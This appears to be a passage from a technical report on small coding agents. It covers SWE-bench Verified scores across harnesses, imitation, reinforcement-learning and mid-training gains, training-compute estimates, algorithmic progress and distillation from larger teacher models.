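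Large models can also perform worse in an unfamiliar harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examined logs from gpt-oss-120b, which had scored 62.4% in OpenAI's harness but 26% in a public one. The model had called a file-editing tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the public harness had no such tool. Mavrin inferred that OpenAI had trained the models with that tool.

Mavrin found the other missing tools by giving the smaller gpt-oss-20b prompts with no tools defined and recording which tools it tried to use. He then built a harness with those tools and the message format from the model's training. gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% in this harness, nearly matching OpenAI's 60.7%. This supports listing it in the record as a 20-billion-parameter model that passed 60%, but only in a harness that matches its training.

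Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano only in the Leaf harness but also tested it in mini-SWE-agent, which makes it possible to separate skill at repairing software from skill with a particular harness. The table combines their results with a test that Nanbeige's developers ran on the untrained model. The untrained model's Leaf score, 39.4%, comes from the main experiment.

| Harness | Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | FrogNano | Gain in points |
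|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 8.3% | – | – |
| OpenHands | 38.8% | – | – |
| Leaf | 39.4% | 61.5% | 22.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.8% | 56.4% | 12.6 |

About 57% of the gain carried over to mini-SWE-agent, the unfamiliar harness. Much of the rest probably came from better use of Leaf, especially since the untrained model had done worse in Leaf than in mini-SWE-agent. Some of the gain that carried over came with better use of the available steps. The untrained model hit the step limit in 31.6% of its mini-SWE-agent attempts, compared with 9.8% for FrogNano.

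Training raised Qwen3.5-4B's best score by 17.7 points. Moving the untrained model from R2E-Gym to mini-SWE-agent raised its score by 35.5 points, twice as much. A developer who had tested the model only in R2E-Gym would have concluded that a 4-billion-parameter model was very bad at the task.

Some of the apparent fall in model size therefore comes from a better fit between models and their tools. This fit best explains the very low scores of 2024, when small models often failed because they couldn't use the harness properly. It can't explain the whole fall, because small models also improved greatly within a single harness. In OpenHands, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% in December 2024, and Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 63.6% in July 2026. OpenHands changed in that time, and Nanbeige had trained its model in it, but familiarity alone can't explain a gain of 43 points with a tenth of the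 parameters.

### SWE-Master and SWE-TRACE

Two earlier agents with 4 billion parameters, both based on the older Qwen3-4B, were trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. One of them, Song and colleagues' SWE-Master-4B, scored 27.6% after imitation and 33.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added less to the 32-billion-parameter version, raising its score from 57.8% to 61.4%.

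Han and colleagues tried to improve both stages for SWE-TRACE-4B. They thought models learned bad habits from ordinary successful trajectories, because teachers often reread files or rerun tests for no reason. At each step they had the teacher propose several actions, such as inspecting a file, editing it or running a test. A program with access to the hidden tests and the location of the bug chose the action that made the most progress for its length. Afterwards they deleted steps that made no difference. A model that imitated ordinary trajectories scored 33.6%, while one that imitated the shortened ones scored 37.8% and generated about a fifth fewer tokens.

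Reinforcement learning on test results alone then lowered the score by 1.6 points to 36.2%, but it raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 59.2% to 61.1%. One likely reason is that the smaller model failed more tasks completely and so learned less from them, though a drop that small on 500 tasks could also be chance.

Han and colleagues got a better result by also grading how the agent worked. For each task, a language model wrote criteria such as which files the agent should examine and what kind of edit it should make. A second model used them to give each attempt a quality score s between 0 and 1. The reward was

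R = (1 − γ)s if the tests failed, and R = γ + (1 − γ)s if they passed,

with γ above one-half. If γ is 0.7, for example, failed attempts earn between 0 and 0.3 and successful ones between 0.7 and 1. A successful attempt always earns more than a failed one, but the rewards now differ even when all the attempts fail, so the model can still learn from a task it never solves. SWE-TRACE-4B reached 38.9% with this reward, 2.7 points more than with tests alone.

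That is only 1.1 points above its score after imitation, whereas FrogNano gained 22.1 points from reinforcement learning. The two projects differed in their starting models, tasks and harnesses, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. FrogNano's starting model could already solve a good share of ordinary tasks, and Kim and colleagues gave it new tasks at the right difficulty after each round. Microsoft also hadn't put FrogNano through an imitation stage, and such a stage might have produced some of the easier gains before reinforcement learning began.

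### Moving agent data into mid-training

By 2026 several groups were teaching models about agent work during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which a model learns from a large amount of more specialized text. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that post-training alone has too few good examples, because expert trajectories are expensive and existing agents solve only a small share of the available issues. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and its 72-billion-parameter model scored 58.5%.

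The best measurements of how much mid-training adds come from Nvidia. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) gave one version of a model 500 billion tokens of mid-training and another version none, then put both through the same imitation training. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. Most of the mid-training data was ordinary material from software projects, including whole projects and past code changes with the discussion around them. Agent trajectories made up 10% of the tokens.

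Mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score after imitation from 60.7% to 64.5%, and the score on a version of the test in several programming languages from 55.8% to 62.8%. It also raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts from 72.2% to 75.0%, which suggests that the model became somewhat more capable as well as more reliable.

Most of the gain from mid-training seems to have come from agent trajectories. In a smaller experiment with 100 billion tokens, the model scored 59.7% without mid-training, 60.5% after mid-training without trajectories and 63.5% with the full mixture. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison once and warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Despite this gain, they kept the share of trajectories low because other groups had found that too much imitation can leave a model with less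 to gain from reinforcement learning.

The effect on unfamiliar harnesses was larger. Across six harnesses, the same 100 billion tokens raised the average SWE-bench Verified score from 48.1% to 59.8%. The score rose by 19 points in OpenAI's Codex harness but by only 3.8 in OpenHands, where the model already did best. The trajectories came from more than ten harnesses, but the experiment can't show whether the gain came from that variety or just from including trajectories. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on the released models, also found that the larger effect of mid-training was on robustness across harnesses. Nvidia used this stage for Super, the larger model, but not for Lightning.

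Researchers disagree about whether a model should also learn to predict what its tools return. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes mid-training on trajectories from five harnesses, with the tools' outputs included so that the model learns how code behaves. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model to predict tool outputs, it scored 27.5%, compared with 37.8% when they masked those outputs. They suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs such as test logs may use up capacity that the model needs for choosing actions. If so, the harm could be greater for small models, but these studies didn't compare models of different sizes.

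There is less evidence for models with only a few billion parameters in total. In *MidTool* (2026), mid-training in tool use let 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 start imitation training with lower error and improve faster. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that 340 billion tokens of mid-training improved a lightweight model's agent performance by more than 6% overall, with diminishing returns as the training went on. Nanbeige's developers started even earlier, adding a small proportion of agent trajectories to pre-training.

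### What each stage contributed

The share of the gain that comes from imitation depends heavily on the starting model. In the table, the starting score of about 4% for the two agents based on Qwen3-4B is an assumption, taken from Olmedo's 2025 measurement of an untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Imitation's share of the gain |
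|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master-32B | 6.2% | 57.8% | 61.4% | 93% |
| SWE-Master-4B | about 4% | 27.6% | 33.4% | about 80% |
| SWE-TRACE-4B | about 4% | 37.8% | 38.9% | about 97% |
| FrogNano | 39.4% | not used | 61.5% | none |

Imitation provided at least four-fifths of the gain for models that could barely work as agents at the start. These shares are approximate, partly because SWE-Master-32B's earlier score of 6.2% was measured with a different harness than its later scores. Reinforcement learning helped FrogNano most, whose starting model could already finish many tasks. In Singhal and colleagues' main experiment, mid-training added about 4 points beyond the gain from imitation.

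The starting model may have contributed more than any of these stages. Several of the 4-billion-parameter results come from the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which makes them easier to compare. Olmedo's untrained model scored 4.0% there in 2025. Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, scored 43.8% without further training outside Alibaba, already above the fully trained SWE-TRACE-4B at 38.9%. Kim and colleagues trained it further to produce FrogNano, which reached 56.4%. About three-quarters of the 52.4-point rise from Olmedo's untrained model to FrogNano came from the better starting model, and a quarter came from Kim and colleagues' training. Their training would account for a larger share in Leaf, where FrogNano does best.

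Nanbeige4.2-3B was also strong before post-training. It beat the pre-trained version of Qwen3.5-4B on all six general tests that its developers report, scoring 63.8% against 51.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Nanbeige's previous 3-billion-parameter model had scored 47.6% on the same test.

Starting models have often had some post-training already, though. Alibaba had already post-trained the version of Qwen3.5-4B that Kim and colleagues used, and it could follow instructions and call tools. Part of the three-quarters therefore probably comes from earlier post-training, but its effect can't be separated from that of better pre-training using the published scores.

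## Whether training compute has fallen along with size

Training compute has fallen much less than model size. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, has about one twenty-fourth as many parameters as Kimi-Dev-72B, which first reached 60% on SWE-bench Verified 13 months earlier. But it took about an eighth as much compute to train. Some other comparisons show a smaller fall in compute, and one shows no fall.

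### Compute at about the same score

Kimi-Dev-72B builds on Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For Nanbeige4.2-3B, which saw 28 trillion tokens and uses its 3 billion parameters twice per token, the total was

2 × 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The fall in compute is therefore

(72/3) × (18/28) × (1/2) ≈ 7.7.

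Training compute would have fallen 24-fold, as model size did, if Nanbeige's developers had used as much data per model as Alibaba and only one pass. The extra data and the second pass together tripled the compute.

The compute used by the second pass is the least certain input. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* reports that a two-pass model keeps about 75% of a standard model's "token efficiency", but doesn't define the term. If it means that the two-pass model processes three-quarters as many tokens with the same compute, the total would be about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the fall nearly 12-fold. But two full passes through the same layers should take twice the arithmetic of one, so 10²⁴ FLOP is the better estimate.

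LogicStar's *SWE-Star* (2026) introduces coding agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, which were trained on the same 18 trillion tokens as Qwen2.5 and then on another 5.5 trillion, mostly code. The table applies the formula to these agents and several earlier ones, counting only active parameters. The FrogNano figure relies on the assumption that its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained on as many tokens as Qwen3, Alibaba's previous generation.

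| Model | Date | Score | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Llama 13B | October 2023 | 0.70% (original SWE-bench) | 13B | 2.5T | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | June 2025 | 60.4% | 72B | 18T | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 64.2% | 32B | 23T | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| SWE-Star-32B | February 2026 | 57.1% | 32B | 23.5T | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| SWE-Star-7B | February 2026 | 36.4% | 7B | 23.5T | 9.9 × 10²³ |
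| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 63.6% | 3B, used twice | 28T | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| FrogNano | September 2026 | 61.5% | 4B | 36T (assumed) | 8.6 × 10²³ |

Total parameters fell 89-fold in a year from GLM-4.5 to Nanbeige4.2-3B, but training compute fell only 4.4-fold. GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters for each token, so it took less compute to train than its total size suggests.

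Nanbeige4.2-3B took about five times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter model of 2023. Their scores are far apart, so this doesn't mean that the minimum compute needed for a given score has risen. But a "small" model of 2026 is small only in parameters. Nanbeige4.2-3B took about three times as much compute as GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens.

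Size and compute fell together in one case. R2E-Gym-32B scored 34.4% in April 2025, and ten months later SWE-Star-7B scored 36.4%, or 32.8% with only one attempt at each task. Both started from Qwen2.5-Coder models pre-trained on the same data, so pre-training the smaller model, which is 4.6 times smaller, took 4.6 times less compute. Because pre-training differed only in model size, the whole improvement came from better post-training.

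OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% in August 2025, in OpenAI's own harness, even though it apparently took much less compute to train than Nanbeige. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. At 40% of the chips' usual peak speed, 210,000 hours comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and even at twice that speed the total would be well below Nanbeige's.

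If that score counts, the compute needed for 60% hasn't measurably fallen since then. The record would also show compute dropping about 26-fold in the two months after Kimi-Dev-72B, which is too fast to be real progress. Kimi-Dev-72B probably used far more compute than the score required.

### Why developers train small models for so long

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more data. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest prediction error for a given amount of compute. Training on far more data than that is called overtraining. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained on about 470 times as many tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of its 10²⁴ FLOP would have been to train a model with about 92 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens.

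The study's fitted formula shows what overtraining costs. With N parameters and D tokens, the predicted error is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more data. For a standard one-pass model with 3 billion parameters trained on 28 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.24 and the third is 0.07, so the error is 0.31 above the minimum. The table gives three ways to reach the same error.

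| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 31B | 0.63 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 3B | 28 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 2B | 360 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Reaching the same error with a model one-tenth the size takes about four times the compute. Going from 3 billion to 2 billion parameters multiplies the compute by almost nine again and requires far more text than any of these developers used. A model with fewer than about 1.4 billion parameters could not reach this error, because the second term of its error alone would exceed 0.31 however much data it was trained on.

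With methods held fixed, this formula implies a minimum size, and training compute climbs steeply as a model approaches it. The figures are rough because the Chinchilla formula was fitted to models trained on far fewer tokens, and better data or architectures change its constants. It also predicts how well a model guesses the next token, not how well it fixes bugs.

Developers accept the extra training compute because a small model takes less compute to run. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the 3-billion-parameter model in the table saves about 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token compared with the 31-billion-parameter one. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 7 trillion tokens of use, or roughly 50 million coding attempts of 131,000 tokens each. A popular model could easily pass that. People who download open-weight models pay to run them themselves, and many have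 computers that can't hold 31 billion parameters.

Nanbeige's *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), on the company's previous small model, cites the cost of running large models and doing research on them as the reasons for working at this scale. To get enough good data, the developers discarded tens of trillions of tokens, kept 12.5 trillion, and repeated the best 6.5 trillion of those at least once, for a total of 23 trillion training tokens.

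The earlier model, Nanbeige4-3B, took about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴, four times as much. Nanbeige's developers fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of both models in the same way on each of three datasets, then compared them on six tests of math, science and coding. Nanbeige4-3B won 17 of the 18 comparisons. Overtraining can't explain why the model trained with less compute did better, so better data or training methods must have helped.

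In one experiment, the developers isolated such a gain by training a model with 1 billion parameters twice on the same trillion tokens, once in random order and once with the best data concentrated toward the end. Changing the order required no extra parameters or compute. The second version scored 34.3% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, against 27.1% for the first. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was only 1.4 points higher.

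### Spending operations instead of parameters

A standard model passes each token through its layers once, and every layer has its own parameters. Adding layers gives the model more steps of computation but also makes it larger. Nanbeige4.2-3B feeds the output of its last layer back into the first for a second pass, which doubles the number of steps without adding parameters.

Its developers found that the loop worked much better when they trained the model with it from the start than when they added it to a finished model. A model trained without its own output as input presumably has to relearn how to use its layers. Using more than two passes improved results only marginally, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. So loops can apparently replace only a small share of parameters with operations.

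The two Nanbeige models have the same number of parameters, but the second used about 2.4 times as much pre-training compute. The pre-trained model's score rose from 70.7% to 81.6% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 36.2% to 53.3% on GPQA, a science test. The developers also improved the data, so these gains don't measure the effect of the loop alone.

### Post-training adds very little compute

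These totals cover only pre-training, but later training adds very little compute for small coding agents. Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, using two to update the model and six to generate attempts.

Suppose each of the model's roughly 256,000 attempts ran to 131,000 tokens, the limit that Kim and colleagues set in their evaluations. At 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it, the total would be at most

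8 × (4 × 10⁹) × 256,000 × 131,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about 0.1% of the estimated compute for pre-training Qwen3.5-4B, and it raised the score by 22 points. The figure leaves out the larger model that wrote the tasks, the attempts that Kim and colleagues used to judge how hard each task was, and attention, the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones.

The hardware gives a looser upper limit that includes everything the machine did. Eight B200 chips can perform at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at the usual precision. A month at that speed would come to 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, or around 5% of the pre-training estimate, and chips run well below peak speed in real training.

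Reinforcement learning on a larger model used more compute, but still a tiny share of what pre-training took. *DeepSWE*, a 2025 blog post from Together AI, describes training a 32-billion-parameter agent on 4,500 tasks for six days with 64 H100 chips. At peak speed, those chips could perform at most about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in that time, less than 0.5% of the compute used to pre-train Qwen3-32B.

Training by imitation can take even less compute. Olmedo got his score of 18.6% by fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400,000 trajectories, about 5.5 billion tokens. One pass over this data takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one five-thousandth of the compute Alibaba had already used to train the model.

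Almost all the compute used to train a small agent therefore goes to the general pre-training of its starting model. Someone who downloads that model has to supply only about the last thousandth of the total.

### Agents trained on nothing but agent sessions

If general pre-training takes nearly all the compute, it matters whether an agent needs it. Two projects in 2026 skipped pre-training and trained models from random parameters, using only recordings of coding agents at work. Larger models produced most of the recordings.

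The nanoswe project trained five such models and tested them on all of SWE-bench Verified in the mini-SWE-agent harness, averaging results over ten attempts per task.

| Total parameters | Training time on one B200 chip | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54B | 2.4 hours | 0.54% |
| 0.90B | 6.3 hours | 2.19% |
| 1.38B | 12 hours | 5.0% |
| 2.82B | 57 hours | 8.47% |
| 5.67B | 182 hours | 11.0% |

The smallest model, nanoswe's 0.54-billion-parameter one, took 18 minutes to train on eight chips and cost about $12. The 2.82-billion-parameter model cost about $285. It was trained on 13.4 billion tokens, which works out to 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute if every parameter is counted. But about 1.1 billion of its parameters are in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic, so the true figure is closer to 1.4 × 10²⁰.

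At a low score of about 11%, by contrast, the compute for training the model itself fell roughly 2,000-fold in under two years, while size barely changed. In December 2024, the 7-billion-parameter SWE-Gym agent scored 10.6%, after pre-training that took about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest nanoswe model scored 11.0% with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming its chips ran at the same speed as those used for the 2.82-billion-parameter model.

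Nanoswe's score is low, and more than tripling the chip time, from 57 hours to 182, added only 2.5 points. General pre-training also clearly helps. Olmedo's model has fewer parameters than the 2.82-billion-parameter nanoswe model and used less than half as much compute for its agent training, but scored more than twice as high in the same harness. Nanoswe's training data included 400,000 mini-coder trajectories, the same number that Olmedo had generated. The nanoswe models can also do almost nothing besides coding. Given an ordinary question, they tend to produce shell commands, patches or nonsense.

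The second project, *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026), trained much smaller models on 1,756,559 sessions from 21 sources. The sessions came from five coding harnesses, including OpenHands and Claude Code, and from some general tool use. Chai converted them all to one format and trained each model on them once, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens.

To choose between designs without running SWE-bench each time, Chai measured how well a model predicted the commands and edits in 495 sessions from projects that were not in the training data. The measure is

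bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p,

where p is the probability the model gives to each token in the agent's tool calls and B is the length of those calls in bytes. A lower value means better prediction, and dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The measure ignores what the tools return. In earlier work, Chai had found that a model's skill at predicting whole sessions ranked models in the wrong order on a test of terminal use, because of the terminal output.

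Chai compared two recipes. The first used the standard Qwen3 design. The second, the "swarm recipe", combined a newer design from the company Thinking Machines Lab with improvements that Chai had found using the bits-per-byte measure. Chai tested the models on 91 easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which at least three small models had solved in earlier nanoswe experiments. Every model had one try per task and up to 100 turns.

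| Non-embedding parameters | Solved with the standard recipe | Solved with the swarm recipe | Compute for the swarm recipe (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million | 0 of 91 | 3 of 91 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| about 340 million | 15 of 91 | 23 of 91 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| about 905 million | 25 of 91 | 34 of 91 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |

The compute figures are based on 62.88 billion tokens and leave out embeddings and attention, which matter more in very small models. The smallest model has 56.3 million parameters in total, more than half of them in its embeddings. Attention could add even more compute. If every token is compared with all earlier ones, attention adds roughly s/(12d) times the 6ND estimate, where s is the input length and d is the width of the model. With 32,768 tokens and a width of 384, which would be plausible for a model this small, attention adds about seven times the estimate. Designs that limit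 most layers to nearby tokens need far less compute for attention.

One task the 22.8-million-parameter model solved was a bug in xarray, a Python library for labeled data. Merging two datasets with a certain option returned the first dataset's own dictionary of attributes instead of a copy, so later changes to the merged attributes also altered the original. The model looked at the project's recent history, printed a section of the file that handles merging and finished after 25 tool calls. The bug report had already suggested returning a copy, so the model mainly had to find where to make the change.

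Chai removed material related to SWE-bench Verified from the training data, and no task description or official fix remains. Of the 484 tasks that can be graded without an internet connection, 453 have no overlap with any patch in the training data, so copying is unlikely to explain most of the successes. But three successes in 91 single attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The 34 tasks solved by the largest model are much firmer evidence.

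These results are not comparable with a score of 60% on the whole test. The 91 tasks are ones that small models had already solved, and solving all of them would give only 18% of the 500. If the largest model failed all the other tasks, its 34 successes would be 7.0% of the 484 gradable tasks, whereas a score of 60% would require about 290. Chai's results show that very little compute is enough for some real repairs, but not that it is enough for the harder ones an agent must also make to score 60% rather than 10%.

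With the swarm recipe, the 341-million-parameter model solved 23 tasks, two fewer than the 906-million-parameter model with the standard recipe, and used about 2.7 times less compute. The data were the same, so most of that saving came from better design. Either score could be off by several tasks, but the swarm recipe also did better at all four sizes that Chai tried.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

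Researchers call the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of ability algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over two years, a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 10²³ at the slowest rate and to 3 × 10²⁰, about what Chai's largest model used, at the fastest. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

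The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It collected more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data became more effective each year. The compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text from Wikipedia and news articles halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The study covers a period before coding agents existed and measures only how well models predict text.

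Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure ability more broadly. Most tests saturate within years or even months, meaning that leading models come to score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They modeled the score of model m on test b as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

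where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

The scale doesn't use compute or date as inputs, so researchers can fix a level of capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. Ho and colleagues found faster progress than earlier studies did, but their results were broadly consistent with those studies.

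This scale predicts scores on some tests badly, including SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than its general capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that some companies train their models more heavily for code. These mismatches also mean that the compute needed for a given level of general ability may be a poor guide to the compute needed for a coding agent.

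The highest figure, 60-fold, comes from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher. It measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later models need to match what an earlier model could do. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can use published methods and the outputs of stronger models, which the first developers did not have. Catch-up progress is also more relevant to small agents, since they nearly always reproduce a skill that larger models already have.

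*Densing Law of LLMs* measured size instead. For each model, the researchers estimated how large a reference model would have to be to get the same scores, then divided that size by the model's real size to get its density. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. The 3.3-month halving time means that the number of parameters needed falls about 12-fold a year.

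Overtraining also raises density, so a 12-fold yearly rise in density doesn't mean that compute fell 12-fold. In the Chinchilla example, replacing the 31-billion-parameter model with the 3-billion-parameter one would count as a tenfold gain in density, although the smaller model took four times the compute to train. Any claim about efficiency based on the shrinking size of agents has the same problem.

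Another difficulty is that a method's benefit can depend on how much compute it is used with. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models, and the resulting losses in efficiency explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

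Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in a small experiment to enormous in a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small models has been much slower than assumed.

That conclusion needs care when applied to small agents, because the models that Gundlach and colleagues call small used little training compute. Nanbeige4.2-3B has few parameters but used 10²⁴ FLOP in training, so it can benefit from methods that work best at large scale. The models by Chai and nanoswe have few parameters and also used little compute, so their low scores may improve more slowly than progress in larger training runs would suggest.

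| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall per year | Agent skill measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | error in predicting text | about 3-fold in compute | no |
| Ho and colleagues | general capability on 38 tests | somewhat faster, in compute | slightly, as one test among many |
| Scher | general capability already reached | up to about 60-fold in compute | not separately |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | scores on five general tests | about 12-fold in parameters | no |
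| GLM-4.5 to Nanbeige4.2-3B | about 64% on SWE-bench Verified | 4.4-fold in compute | yes |
| Kimi-Dev-72B to Nanbeige4.2-3B | about 60% on SWE-bench Verified | 6.6-fold in compute | yes |

The two rates based directly on agents are at the lower end of Barnett's range. Each is calculated from a single pair of models, and taking gpt-oss-20b into account would reduce the rate since August 2025 to zero. The rates also exclude the compute that went into any larger models whose outputs Nanbeige's developers used for training.

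## How much small agents owe to larger models

Most small coding agents in the record learned partly from larger models, whose training compute the estimates so far leave out. A larger model can help in four ways:

- It can attempt tasks itself, so that the small model can imitate its trajectories.
- It can write practice tasks for the small model to solve on its own.
- It can judge attempts, either to reward the small model or to choose which trajectories it should imitate.
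- It can write or clean up text for pre-training.

Trajectories help most directly because they contain the teacher's decision at every step, while a task contains only a problem and a way to check the answer. The table shows where several leading small agents got everything except their pre-training text.

| Agent | Trajectories it imitated | Tasks | Judge of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-coder 4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | planted bugs, described by a language model | none described |
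| SERA-8B | GLM-4.6 | GLM-4.6 | overlap between two patches |
| SWE-TRACE-4B | a teacher model | bugs planted by a language model | tests and a language model |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | agents in several harnesses | real code changes and model-written tasks | tests and a judge model |
| FrogNano | none in its own training | a separate, stronger model | tests |
| NorthCUA-Nano | AI agents | people's requests, with files supplied by an AI agent | an AI evaluator and programs |

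Nanbeige's developers pre-trained their own model, and *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* reports that they increased the share of synthetic questions and answers in its training text. The other five agents started from Alibaba's models, so they inherited the effects of whatever training text Alibaba had used.

### Two clear cases of distillation

The simplest case is mini-coder. Olmedo had Qwen3-Coder-30B use mini-SWE-agent to try to fix practice bugs, and collected 400,000 trajectories. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 4.0% to 26.8%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 25.1% to 60.2%, so the model probably learned new repairs and did not just become more consistent.

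This teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, fewer than its 4-billion-parameter student.

SERA-8B's training data came from GLM-4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues ran it on 121 software projects:

1. A program picks a function at random and tells GLM-4.6 that there is a bug related to it, of a type drawn from a list of 51. Nobody has planted a bug, so there may be nothing wrong.
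2. GLM-4.6 explores the code and changes something anyway. It might handle a missing case, correct the documentation or reorganize the code.
3. GLM-4.6 writes a request for that change, in the style of a GitHub pull request.
4. In a new attempt, GLM-4.6 sees only the request and tries to make the same change.

No tests are run. The only check compares the patches from the two attempts, P₁ and P₂:

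r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|.

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6. Even this loose check was unnecessary with up to 7,400 training examples, since trajectories with no overlap worked about as well as perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from a failed attempt how to turn an intention into an edit.

GLM-4.6 generated about 72,000 trajectories, and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air generated about 140,000 more. Dettmers says the team gave up on running tests because it had only 32 GPUs and, at that point, basically one person on the project.

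Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000 on data and training to produce a 32-billion-parameter version with this method, and it beat earlier fully open agents. They estimate that reaching the same score with reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of pre-training the student and the teacher.

### Whether students pass their teachers

None of these student models outscored its teacher on the full SWE-bench Verified. The mini-coder scores were measured with mini-SWE-agent, and the SERA scores with a context of 32,000 tokens.

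| Student | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score | Student's score as a share of teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-coder 1.7B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18.6% | 33.2% | 56% |
| mini-coder 4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.8% | 33.2% | 81% |
| SERA-8B | GLM-4.5-Air | 31.7% | 50.5% | 63% |
| SERA-8B | GLM-4.6 | 31.7% | 60.8% | 52% |
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | 50.5% | 92% |
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.6 | 49.5% | 60.8% | 81% |

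SERA-8B scored the same with GLM-4.5-Air or GLM-4.6 as its teacher, although GLM-4.6 itself scores about ten points higher. The 32-billion-parameter version gained about three points from the better teacher, so the 8-billion-parameter score seems to have been limited by the student model rather than the teacher.

A stronger teacher can still greatly improve a suitable student. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on 71,498 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the score of a model with 30 billion total parameters from 22% to 60%. That is 13 points below the score Song and colleagues list for DeepSeek-V3.2.

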